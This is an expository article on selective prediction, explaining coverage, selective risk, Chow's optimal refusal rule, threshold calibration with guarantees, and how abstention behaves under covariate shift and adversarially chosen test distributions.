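# Selective prediction under worst-case distributions: when a classifier may refuse and what refusal costs

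## What a classifier that may refuse is and how it is scored

A selective classifier is a classifier that may decline to label an input. An ordinary classifier for lung scans must label every scan "normal" or "abnormal". A selective one can also refuse, in which case the scan usually goes to a radiologist, a more expensive test or a larger model. Other names for roughly the same idea include classification with a reject option, abstention and reliable learning. Refusal makes sense when a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, as is often true in medicine and content moderation. But someone has to deal with the refused inputs, and a system that refuses most inputs is not much use.

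The older theory assumes that inputs come from one fixed distribution, and the goal is to find the best refusal rule for that distribution. In later work, the goal is a guarantee that holds across a class of possibilities, including test inputs that an adversary picks. Both use the same few quantities to score a classifier, and two of these are easy to confuse.

### Coverage and two kinds of error

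*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a selective classifier as an ordinary classifier h paired with a selection function g, where g(x) is the probability that the system answers on input x. In most systems g(x) is either 1 (answer) or 0 (refuse), and if g is 1 everywhere, the pair is equivalent to an ordinary classifier. Working systems usually build g from a confidence score and answer only when the score reaches a threshold.

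Suppose such a system meets 1,000 scans, answers on 800 of them and gets 40 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the answered inputs only, is 40 out of 800, or 5%. Its joint error, the share of all inputs that are both answered and wrong, is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. One line connects the three:

joint error = selective risk × coverage

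At 80% coverage, the two error figures are close, so confusing them does little harm. But suppose a system answers only 20 of the 1,000 scans and gets 10 of them wrong. Its joint error is 1% and its coverage is 2%, so half of its answers are wrong. Advertising "1% error" would be accurate in a sense, but it would mislead a doctor relying on one of those answers.

The difference between joint error and selective risk matters in ordinary evaluations too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The paper's "error rate" is joint error, which fell by about two thirds, from 75% to 26%. Selective risk fell much less, from about 76%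 to about 54%. The newer model gives far fewer wrong answers, but when it does answer, it is still wrong slightly more often than not.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends selective risk for a system with one fixed threshold, since a patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know how often the system is wrong about the scans it accepts. To compare systems across many thresholds, the paper uses joint error, which it calls "generalized risk", because this measure counts undetected failures over all the cases the system processes.

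Work on shifted and adversarial inputs also usually bounds joint error. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), for instance, bounds the probability that a test input is both answered and misclassified. Dividing such a bound by coverage gives a bound on selective risk. A joint error of at most 1% means a selective risk of at most 2% if the system answers half of the test inputs, and of at most 50% if it answers 2% of them. Coverage and error must be measured on the same inputs. If a system answers 98% of ordinary inputs but only 2% of shifted ones, dividing a 1% bound for the shifted inputs by 98% would suggest a selective risk of about 1%, when the true figure could be 50%.

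### Charging for a refusal

A system that refuses everything has a joint error of zero (its selective risk is undefined, since it is zero divided by zero). Any sensible score therefore has to penalize refusals somehow.

The simplest scoring rule gives a right answer a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1, and a refusal a fixed penalty c between 0 and 1. The average loss is then the joint error plus c times the share of refused inputs. Kalai and Kanade (2021) use this loss in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, writing α for c. On the SimpleQA figures, c = 0.25 gives gpt-5-thinking-mini a loss of 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.39, against about 0.75 for o4-mini. gpt-5-thinking-mini stays ahead whenever c is below about 0.96. At c = 1, a refusal counts the same as an error, so the loss is one minus accuracy, and o4-mini comes out slightly ahead with 0.76 against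 0.78. Ranking models by accuracy alone therefore amounts to setting c to 1, which few people would choose if asked directly.

Choosing c is difficult. A hospital may know that its radiologists can reread 200 scans a day, but not how many second readings are as bad as one missed tumour. The alternative is to set a limit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, distinguish two versions. The "bounded-improvement" model caps the selective risk and maximises coverage, while the "bounded-abstention" model caps the share of refusals and minimises the selective risk.

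The 2021 preprint of that paper reports a proof that a penalty for each refusal, a cap on refusals and a cap on selective risk all lead to the same prediction strategy. A builder still has to choose among them, because each leaves a different quantity uncontrolled when inputs get harder. With a penalty, the queue of refused scans can keep growing. A cap on refusals keeps the queue from growing, but the error rate among the answered scans rises. A cap on selective risk limits that error rate but lets coverage fall, to zero if necessary.

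### Origins

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the machine reading of printed characters, which worn print and noise in the device can corrupt, as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow minimised the expected risk under weights fixed in advance for each outcome and, as an alternative, the error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. These solutions assume that the designer knows the distributions in full. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, assumed nothing about the distribution. Their learner sees labelled examples and produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They called the learner reliable if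 the program is never wrong when it outputs "Yes" or "No". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also required the learner to be useful, meaning that with high probability the program refuses on at most a small fraction of inputs. They gave the example of a program that has learned from labelled cases who counts as a dependent under tax law. If it cannot classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives are all dead, it should output "I don't know" rather than misclassify her.

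These definitions are still in use. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extends the requirement for reliable answers to shifted and attacked test data, and *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies coverage and selective risk to image-captioning models.

### Terms for learning from examples

Chow assumed the distribution was known, but a learner in Rivest and Sloan's setting has only a sample. We need some terms to describe what that learner can and cannot know.

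Training inputs come from the training distribution P, and the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the test distribution Q. Under covariate shift, Q differs from P, but the rule f that labels inputs stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because its training data contained none. The scans have changed, but the definition of an abnormal lung has not. If a legislature redefined which images are illegal, f would change, and a guarantee for covariate shift would no longer cover a filter for such images.

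The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. If children make up 10% of a clinic's patients in training and 40% in use, and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.3. Goldwasser and colleagues use this distance to bound the refusal rate on Q, which is at most the distance plus the rate of false refusals, meaning refusals on ordinary inputs from P. A classifier with a 2% false refusal rate would therefore refuse at most 32% of that clinic's new patients.

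The hypothesis class is the learner's set of candidate labelling rules. A simple example is the class of temperature thresholds, where each rule labels a patient feverish if the thermometer reads t degrees or more, for some t. The setting is realizable if some threshold labels every patient correctly. The agnostic setting does not assume that such a threshold exists, so it allows for a healthy patient whose thermometer reads 39.0 after a drink of hot tea.

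Suppose for now that the setting is realizable and the learner has seen two patients, a healthy one at 37.0 and a feverish one at 38.2. The version space is the set of rules in the class that agree with every labelled example so far, which here are the thresholds above 37.0 and up to 38.2. The disagreement region is the set of inputs that at least two rules in the version space label differently, which here are the readings strictly between 37.0 and 38.2. For example, a threshold of 37.5 makes 37.6 a fever, but a threshold of 38 does not. The learner can be certain of the label outside this region, and can avoid ever being wrong by refusing inside it.

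That certainty no longer holds when the sample includes the tea drinker. If it also includes another feverish patient at 38.5, no threshold fits all four patients. An empirical risk minimiser is a procedure that returns the rule in the class with the fewest errors on a given labelled sample. Here it would return some threshold above 37.0 and up to 38.2, which misclassifies only the tea drinker. Much of the later theory treats this procedure as a ready-made component and counts how often an algorithm has to call it.

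The VC dimension, d, measures how rich a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because moving t can give a single reading either label, but no threshold can label the lower of two different readings a fever and the higher one healthy. Intervals, which label everything between a and b positive, have VC dimension 2. In the realizable setting with P equal to Q, as Kalai and Kanade recall, any rule that fits n labelled examples has, with high probability, an error rate of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the VC dimension therefore requires roughly twice as many examples to reach the same error rate.

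### One distribution, or the worst of many

Write L(Q, f) for a classifier's expected loss when test inputs come from Q and f gives the true labels. A guarantee for one distribution bounds L(Q, f) for the particular Q and f at hand. A worst-case guarantee names a class of pairs (Q, f) and bounds the largest value of L(Q, f) over that class. The two can rank classifiers differently. Imagine two classifiers and two hospitals, with nine tenths of the patients at the first hospital:

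| | Loss at first hospital | Loss at second hospital | Expected loss over all patients | Largest expected loss at either hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2% | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Classifier B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A designer who knows the mix of patients should take A. A designer who has to sell the system to a single hospital, without knowing which one, will prefer B for its protection, even though B's average loss is two percentage points higher than A's if the mix matches the table.

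El-Yaniv and Wiener set out the worst case as a game. The learner chooses an algorithm, and an adversary who knows that choice picks the input distribution P and a true labelling rule from the hypothesis class. The algorithm then receives a random training sample and outputs a selective classifier. A positive result bounds both selective risk and coverage, and the two bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the adversary picked. The adversary may choose any P, but training and test inputs both come from it.

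Goldwasser and colleagues remove the restriction and allow any P, any Q and any f in the class. To compensate, their learner is transductive, meaning that it sees the unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to answer. An image filter could do this if it ran once a day over everything users had uploaded. Even so, no learner can guarantee a low refusal rate on an arbitrary Q, because Q may consist entirely of inputs unlike anything in training. They therefore require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false refusal rate on P and the joint error on Q add up to at most ε. With ε at 2%, a classifier could meet that requirement with a false refusal rate of 1% on P, a joint error of 1% on Q and a coverage of 2% on Q, in which case half of its answers on Q would be wrong.

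## The best refusal rule when test inputs follow one distribution

If the designer knows the full distribution, as Chow assumed, and test inputs follow it, the best refusal rule requires one comparison per input. Most later work tries to approximate that comparison from a finite sample.

### Chow's rule

The best answer for an input x is its most probable label. The conditional error r(x) is the probability that this label is wrong, which is one minus the largest label probability. Answering x gives an expected loss of r(x), and refusing gives a loss of c. The choice on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the smaller expected loss on each input also minimizes the average loss. Chow found this rule, which answers if r(x) is below c and refuses if it is above. If the two are equal, either choice is optimal.

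*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that with two labels, the system refuses when the probability of the positive label lies between c and 1 − c, where c is the penalty for refusing. At c = 0.2, the system only needs to determine whether that probability is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8. It predicts the positive label whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time, so a two-label system should never refuse when c is above one half.

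Suppose three types of input make up 60%, 30% and 10% of cases, and the best label for each is wrong 5%, 20% and 45% of the time. A system that always answers has an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.135. If each refusal counts as a loss of c = 0.15, Chow's rule answers the first type and refuses the other two, for an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. That is a third less, but the system refuses 40% of cases, and it would have labelled about three quarters of those correctly.

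| Inputs answered | Coverage | Joint error | Selective risk | Loss at c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type only | 60% | 3% | 5% | 0.09 |
| First type and half of the second | 75% | 6% | 8% | 0.0975 |
| First and second types | 90% | 9% | 10% | 0.105 |
| Everything | 100% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 0.135 |

### Limits in place of a price

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* derives the best rule for a designer who caps either refusals or selective risk instead of assigning a penalty to each refusal.

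Suppose selective risk may not exceed 8%. Answering only the first type gives 5%, and adding all of the second type gives 10%, so the system can answer only some of the second type. The first type's error rate is 3 percentage points below the limit, which allows 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 of excess error from the second type. The second type's error rate is 12 points above the limit, so answering all of it would add 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036, twice what is allowed. The system therefore answers each input of the second type with probability 1/2, and its coverage is 75%. Minimizing selective risk at 75% coverage gives the same rule.

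An 8% limit on the average error over answered inputs still allows answers to some inputs with a conditional error above 8%. Half of the inputs of the second type are answered, each with a 20% chance of error. A hospital that wants no accepted scan to carry a risk above 8% needs Chow's rule with c = 0.08, which limits coverage to 60%. The 8% limit on the average corresponds to c = 0.20, the conditional error at which the rule chooses randomly between answering and refusing.

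All three rules rank inputs by conditional error and answer those with the lowest error. Suppose a rule instead answered a group of inputs with a conditional error of 30% and refused an equally common group whose conditional error is 10%. Answering the second group and refusing the first would keep coverage the same and reduce errors, so the original rule was not the best. The same argument works even for a mediocre classifier, as long as r(x) is the error of that classifier's label.

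Coin tossing matters only when many inputs share the conditional error at the boundary. If the system had to accept or refuse all inputs of the second type together, the 8% limit would reduce its coverage to 60%. With a continuous score, ties are rare, so no coin toss is needed. Chow's rule, which assigns a penalty to each refusal, never needs one because accepting and refusing have the same expected loss at the boundary.

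Accounts differ on who first solved the constrained problems. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the best rule for a bounded refusal rate, whereas *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes solutions to both constrained problems as known only in special cases. The second paper's proofs cover any finite number of labels and any loss function, and give necessary and sufficient conditions.

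An ideal rule would refuse only wrong answers. If it refused a fraction a of all cases, the error rate on the rest would fall from μ to (μ − a)/(1 − a). Any rule must therefore refuse at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases to bring the error rate down to a limit α. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes a version of this lower bound as a feasibility test for language models. To reach a risk of 0.10 on a task of finding names in text, a model with 72 billion parameters and a base risk of 0.24 has to refuse at least 15.6% of cases, and a model with 3 billion parameters and a base risk of 0.42 has to refuse at least 35.6%.

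In the three-type example, the floor for an 8% limit is 6%, but the best rule refuses 25%. It refuses more than the floor because nobody can tell from the inputs which fifth of the second type the classifier will get wrong, so avoiding those errors means also refusing many inputs it would get right.

### Estimating the ranking

In practice the designer has to estimate the conditional error r(x). The usual shortcut, called the plug-in rule, is to train a model that outputs a probability for each label and use one minus the largest probability as the estimate. Most neural network classifiers already produce such numbers with a final softmax step, which turns the network's raw scores (logits) into positive numbers that sum to 1.

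Those numbers may be on the wrong scale. Suppose the model estimates the conditional error of the second type at 10% when it is really 20%. At c = 0.15, the system would answer the second type, and its loss would be 0.105 instead of 0.09. The order of the three types is still right, so a different threshold fixes the problem. A wrong order is harder to fix. If the model rates the third type as safer than the second, then at 75% coverage it answers all of the first and third types and a sixth of the second. Its selective risk is 11.3%, compared with 8% under the right order, and no threshold on that score does better at the same coverage.

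*Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which should help most when a model is overconfident about some classes but not others.

The distinction between scale and order also explains why recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, may not improve selective prediction much. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. It attributes the gap to noisy labels, a model too simple for the task, bad ranking, sampling error, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and shifts in the data. Recalibration that stretches or squeezes the scores rarely changes their order, so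 it does little to fix bad ranking. It is still useful to a designer who has set a penalty c for refusing and wants to use c directly as the threshold.

Another option is to train the score itself. Any function that puts inputs in the same order as r(x) works, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives two ways to learn one for a finished classifier. The first trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each labelled example. Under squared error, the best prediction is r(x). The second compares examples in pairs and penalises scores that rank high-loss mistakes as safe. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the paper's experiments only compare examples within chunks of about 500. With either method, a designer can later change the limit by moving the threshold, without retraining.

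Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat the score as a test between two hypotheses, first that the classifier gets the input right and second that it gets it wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among tests that wrongly reject the first hypothesis equally often, the one that thresholds the likelihood ratio wrongly accepts it least often. Here the ratio is the density of x among correctly classified inputs divided by its density among misclassified ones.

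For a known distribution, this gives the same ranking as Chow's rule. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio equals (1 − r(x))/r(x) times a constant, so it falls as the conditional error rises. In the three-type example, the ratios are about 3.0, 0.62 and 0.19. The account is more useful as a guide to estimation. For instance, it implies that the largest softmax probability is an optimal score if the model is calibrated. If the model is calibrated and nearly all the probability falls on the top two labels, the gap between the two largest logits is also optimal.

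It also suggests new scores. Heng and Soh group labelled examples by whether the network classified them correctly, then score a new input by how much closer its internal representation lies to the correct group than to the incorrect one. They tested this on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Averaged over all coverage levels, selective risk was 9.1% with the largest softmax probability and 4.8% with the logit gap. The new score, based on nearest neighbours, reached 4.6%, and adding the logit gap to it lowered the risk to 4.0%. The logit gap alone, a simple subtraction that needs no stored examples, therefore gave most of the improvement over softmax. The improvement on Amazon product reviews was hardly worth the extra work, with the best combination at 11.9% and softmax alone at 12.2%.

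### Setting the threshold on held-out data

Even with a good ranking, we still have to choose a threshold for refusing. If we try many thresholds on labelled cases not used in training and keep the one with the highest coverage that meets the limit, it will have met the limit partly by luck.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives an early deep-learning procedure for choosing a refusal threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk. The procedure takes a trained network, a confidence score, the risk limit and a tolerated failure probability δ, then runs a binary search over thresholds. At each of the k steps, it counts the errors among the accepted cases and computes the highest true error rate that would produce that many errors or fewer with probability at least δ/k. Dividing δ by k accounts for testing k thresholds on the same data.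 With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at once, so any threshold whose bound is under the limit is safe to use.

This protection requires more labelled data. With 5,000 labelled cases, the search takes 13 steps. At δ = 0.001, certifying a 1% limit then requires more than 900 accepted cases even if the system classifies them all correctly, and several thousand if it makes a realistic number of mistakes.

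Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using a network with 93.5% accuracy and about 5,000 images to set the threshold. When the error rate on answered images was limited to 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 96% and got 4.9% wrong. Both error rates are within the limits, but the published guarantees look too strong. For the 1% limit, the classifier accepted about 3,900 of the threshold-setting images and got 31 wrong, an error rate of 0.79%. The paper reports a bound of 0.99%, but its formula gives about 1.5% at the stated δ. Anyone reusing the method should recompute the bound from the raw counts.

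Conformal risk control is a newer alternative with a weaker guarantee. The standard version, described in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026), picks the lowest threshold at which the average loss on the calibration cases stays within the limit even after adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 5% limit on joint error, at most 49 cases can be both answered and wrong. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 5%. That expectation also averages over possible calibration sets, so a hospital that calibrates once could draw an unlucky set and get a threshold that is too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv's kind of guarantee limits the chance of that to δ.

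The standard proof requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case. Joint error meets this condition, since a higher threshold can only turn answers into refusals, but selective risk does not. If a system gives ten answers and one is wrong, its selective risk is 10%. If a higher threshold makes it refuse one of the cases it had answered correctly, its selective risk rises to about 11%.

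Angelopoulos handles selective risk by giving each case a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and α for a refusal, where α is the limit on selective risk. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the expected loss is at most α. This loss is Chow's with c = α, and the condition means that the system must do no worse than one that refuses everything. Since this loss can also rise with the threshold, Angelopoulos corrects for instability by lowering the target by the amount the average loss changes when the procedure chooses its threshold without the case it is about to score.

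On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% on answered images, the correction was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without it and just above 90% with it. A competing method with a guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv's type, at δ = 0.1, was much more conservative and so answered fewer images. There is good evidence for the corrected procedure, but it does not yet have a complete finite-sample guarantee, because the correction is itself estimated from resampled calibration data and Angelopoulos leaves a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work.

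Some systems calibrate again after refusing, for example to output a short list of possible diagnoses for each accepted patient. Conformal methods assume that cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, point out that selection can break this assumption if the refusal threshold depends on the calibration cases but not on the new one. They therefore compute the threshold from all the inputs, including the new one, so that every case is treated the same way. This makes the guarantee exact, but the system has to redo the computation for every test input. Another variant computes the threshold only once, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

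### How refusal can reduce the need for data

So far refusal has only had drawbacks, but the option to refuse can also reduce the number of examples, n, that a designer needs to learn the classifier itself.

In the agnostic setting, where no rule in the hypothesis class need be perfect, the learner's error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by an amount of order √(d/n), with d the VC dimension. Halving this excess takes four times as many examples, and without further assumptions no method that always answers can improve on that order. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, let a two-label learner refuse at a price of ½ − p, slightly less than the average cost of a random guess. With high probability, its loss exceeds the error rate of the best rule that always answers by at most the order of

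d log(n/d) / (np)

Halving this excess takes only a little more than twice as many examples.

The slow rate comes from rules that do about equally well on the sample but disagree on many inputs. The learner cannot tell which is better, and picking the wrong one can substantially raise its error rate. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm uses half of the sample to find the rule with the fewest errors and all the rules that come close to it. It pairs each of these with the best one, answers where the two agree and refuses where they disagree. It then uses the other half of the sample to pick the pair with the lowest loss.

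Refusing works here because, with two labels, exactly one of two disagreeing rules is right on any input, so their error rates average ½ on the region where they disagree. A refusal incurs a loss of ½ − p, which is p less than the expected loss from choosing between the rules at random. If the region is large, the total reduction in loss outweighs the learner's uncertainty, and if it is small, picking the wrong rule adds little loss.

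The paper stresses that p can be tiny, and gives the example of a refusal price of 0.49. The new bound still has the faster rate at that price, but p is in its denominator, so, leaving out constants, it beats the old bound only beyond about two million examples per unit of VC dimension. At a price of 0.25, about 700 are enough. The algorithm must also search through all the near-best rules, which may be impractical for a rich class.

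Limits on errors do not necessarily bring the same benefit. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) cap the error rate separately for each of two classes. Separate caps are useful when one class is rare. If 2% of scans are abnormal, a system that calls every scan normal has an error rate of only 2% but misses every sick patient. Their learner picks a region for each class that contains enough of that class's members, and refuses where the regions overlap. Its refusal rate exceeds the lowest possible by an amount of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better in the worst case.

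One result concerns excess loss over a rule that always answers, and the other concerns excess refusals over the best pair of regions, so they do not show that error limits are always harder to handle than penalties for refusing. But they do suggest that a designer with a strict limit for each class should not count on the fast rate. Kalan and colleagues also construct a case in which a system without randomness must refuse everything to keep both error rates strictly below their limits, although it would never have to refuse if the rates could equal the limits. Their learner therefore either exceeds the limits by a small margin or randomises, occasionally replacing a class's region with the whole input space. When it randomises, the limits hold on average over the random choices.

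### The assumption behind the guarantees

Every guarantee in this section assumes that test cases come from the same source as the cases used for learning and calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv, like Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, require independent draws from one distribution, while the conformal methods mostly need only exchangeability. Neither condition holds if the mix of inputs changes. If the first two types in the example swapped shares, the rule that met the 8% limit would have a selective risk of 12.5%, even though each type's conditional error stayed the same.

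## Choosing what the worst case ranges over

A designer who expects the inputs to change has to decide which changes to guard against. A worst-case guarantee covers every choice open to an imagined adversary, so its strength depends on what those choices are. It also depends on when the adversary chooses, because one who has seen the finished classifier can do more damage than one who had to choose beforehand.

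### Four worst cases

| The adversary picks | Order of moves | What the learner has seen when it chooses its refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling rule | The designer picks an algorithm, then the adversary picks the rule and one distribution for both training and use | Labelled training examples |
| A test distribution from a limited set | The designer fixes the set and trains the classifier, then the adversary picks from the set | Labelled training examples and the definition of the set |
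| Any test distribution | The designer picks an algorithm, then the adversary picks the distribution | Labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs |
| Any sequence of inputs | The adversary picks an input, the learner answers or refuses, and the cycle repeats | Earlier inputs, with some or all of their labels |

The first row is El-Yaniv and Wiener's game. Kalai and Kanade let the adversary choose the labelling rule later, after the learner has received its labelled training examples and the unlabelled test inputs. The adversary must then pick a rule that fits the training labels. The learner has enough information to work out which of these rules would hurt it most and to choose its refusals to limit that damage.

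A limited set of distributions might contain every possible mix of patients from five known hospitals. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study agents that may stop partway through a task. They point out that robust methods of this kind in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, require choosing the set in advance. A guarantee for the five hospitals doesn't cover a sixth whose patients are unlike any of theirs.

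Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a harsher order of moves for arbitrary test distributions. The learner first trains a classifier h. An adversary then inspects h, the training data and the learner's code, and replaces any number of the real test inputs. The learner decides what to refuse only after seeing the resulting test set. Their algorithm is deterministic, so the adversary can work out in advance which inputs the learner would refuse in any given test set.

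When inputs arrive in sequence, an oblivious adversary fixes them all at the start, while an adaptive one can react to the learner's earlier answers. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) covers both. It also covers a "censored" version in which the learner sees the correct label only if it answered, so refusing reduces the information it gets as well as its coverage.

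### Refusal rules that survive a change of inputs

Suppose the designer knows the exact probability of each label at every input, and only the test distribution Q over inputs is unknown. If each refusal incurs a loss of c, the same rule is best for every Q. The average loss under Q is a weighted sum of the losses at individual inputs, and Q determines only the weights. Chow's rule incurs the smaller of c and the conditional error r(x) at every input, so no other rule has a lower average loss under any Q. Its average loss is at most the largest value of min(r(x), c), which never exceeds c.

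The three types of input from the previous section have shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and conditional errors of 5%, 20% and 45%. If the first two types swap shares, Chow's rule at c = 0.15 still answers only the first type. Its loss rises from 0.09 to 0.12 and its refusals rise from 40% to 70%, but no other rule would have a lower loss on the new mix.

A threshold chosen to meet a limit on selective risk or coverage does not have this property. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that calculating such a threshold requires the distribution of inputs as well as the label probabilities. Under an 8% limit on selective risk, the best rule for the original mix answers half of the second type. After the swap, the best rule answers an eighth of that type, and coverage falls from 75% to 37.5%.

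A designer who wants the 8% limit to hold for every Q cannot answer the second type at all, because Q might contain nothing else. The limit on the average becomes a limit on every answered input, so the designer again needs Chow's rule with c = 0.08. Guaranteeing 75% coverage for every Q is even less attractive, because the system must then answer each type at least 75% of the time, including the third, where it is wrong 45% of the time.

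### Uncertain label probabilities

Estimates of the label probabilities are least reliable where training examples are scarce. Suppose refusing incurs a loss of c = 0.25, and the designer knows only that the probability of label 1 at some input is between 0.60 and 0.95.

Suppose the chance of label 1 is between 0.60 and 0.95, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and refusing has a fixed loss of 0.25. A Bayesian classifier averages over the possible chances. If the average is the midpoint, 0.775, answering "1" has an expected loss of 0.225, which is less than the loss from refusing, so the classifier answers. A minimax classifier instead minimises the largest possible expected loss. It refuses because answering "1" would have an expected loss of 0.40 if the chance of label 1 were 0.60.

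Which choice is better depends on the true chance. If it is 0.60, answering has an expected loss 0.15 higher than refusing, and if it is 0.95, refusing has an expected loss 0.20 higher than answering. Regret is the extra loss compared with the better choice in hindsight. A designer who wanted to minimise the largest possible regret would therefore answer, at least if the choice has to be all or nothing. Designers who want protection against the worst case therefore have to specify whether "worst" refers to loss or to regret.

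More data can make this kind of refusal unnecessary. If further labelled examples narrowed the range to 0.80–0.90, the Bayesian and minimax rules would both answer. But if the true chance is 0.70, more data will only confirm that refusing is right at this penalty.

Treating each input separately can also exaggerate the worst-case loss. If one unknown rule determines all the labels, the worst label at one input may rule out the worst label at another.

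### Test inputs in a gap between training examples

Suppose inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and an unknown cut-off separates negative inputs below it from positive inputs at or above it. The highest negative training example is at 0.48 and the lowest positive one is at 0.52, so the cut-off is between them.

If test inputs are spread evenly over the line, a classifier with its threshold at 0.50 misclassifies at most 2% of them. Refusing every input in the gap removes those errors but lowers coverage by 4 percentage points. Many designers could accept either the errors or the lower coverage.

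Now suppose every test input is 0.49. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.50 labels them all negative, which is wrong every time if the true cut-off is 0.485. The learner must either risk mislabeling every input or refuse them all.

A test input is unlikely to fall in the gap if training and test inputs come from the same distribution. If 0.49 were common among test inputs, it would probably also appear in the training data, with its label. A new input can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the cut-off than every training example on its side. Among n training examples and one new input, at most two can be the closest on their side, and the new input is as likely as any other to be one of them. Its chance of falling in the gap is therefore at most 2/(n + 1), averaged over training samples, or 4% with 49 examples. The adversary can put every test input there only if it can choose the test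 distribution separately from the training distribution.

An adversary who controls the sequence can keep the learner in this position even while revealing every label. It starts with the input 0.50. If the label is positive, the cut-off lies between 0.48 and 0.50, so the adversary next chooses 0.49. Because it always picks the middle of the remaining gap, the earlier labels never determine the next one.

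### Repeating a single error

An adversary can also exploit a classifier that is almost always right. Suppose a content filter is wrong about one image in 100,000. A spammer who finds one of these images can upload it 10,000 times, and the filter will be wrong every time. Goldwasser and colleagues use this argument to show that a low error rate on ordinary inputs does not protect against an arbitrary test distribution.

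Suppose each input has one correct label, and the designer fixes the classifier and its refusal rule in advance. If the system answers even one possible input wrongly, Q can put all its probability on that input, making the joint error 100%. The system can therefore guarantee a low joint error for every Q only if every answer it gives is correct.

Confidence thresholds rarely come close to that standard. Even with a 1% limit on errors, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network gave wrong answers on about 7 in every 1,000 test images. Someone who could submit similar images and check the answers would need about 140 tries, on average, to find an image the network gets wrong, and could then submit it repeatedly.

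The learner can do better if it chooses its refusals after the test inputs arrive. Each copy of a spammer's image may look ordinary, but 10,000 copies in one batch are suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point with a cluster of unusual lung scans and with intervals on a line.

Suppose the true rule labels everything inside some interval positive, and all the training examples are negative. The interval could lie in the gap between any two neighbouring training examples, so a refusal rule fixed in advance would have to refuse almost everything to guarantee no errors. A learner that sees the test inputs first can refuse only the gaps that contain more than k test inputs, for some small k, and label everything else negative. The true interval contains no training example, so it lies within a single gap. If the learner refuses that gap, it makes no errors, and otherwise it makes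 at most k.

### Why learning under arbitrary shift requires refusal

Without refusal, a learner cannot guarantee low error under worst-case covariate shift, even if it sees a batch of test inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) consider a learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs and has to label everything. They show that for any such learner and any sample sizes, there is a case of covariate shift in which, with probability at least one half, its error on the test distribution is at least one half, which is no better than tossing a coin.

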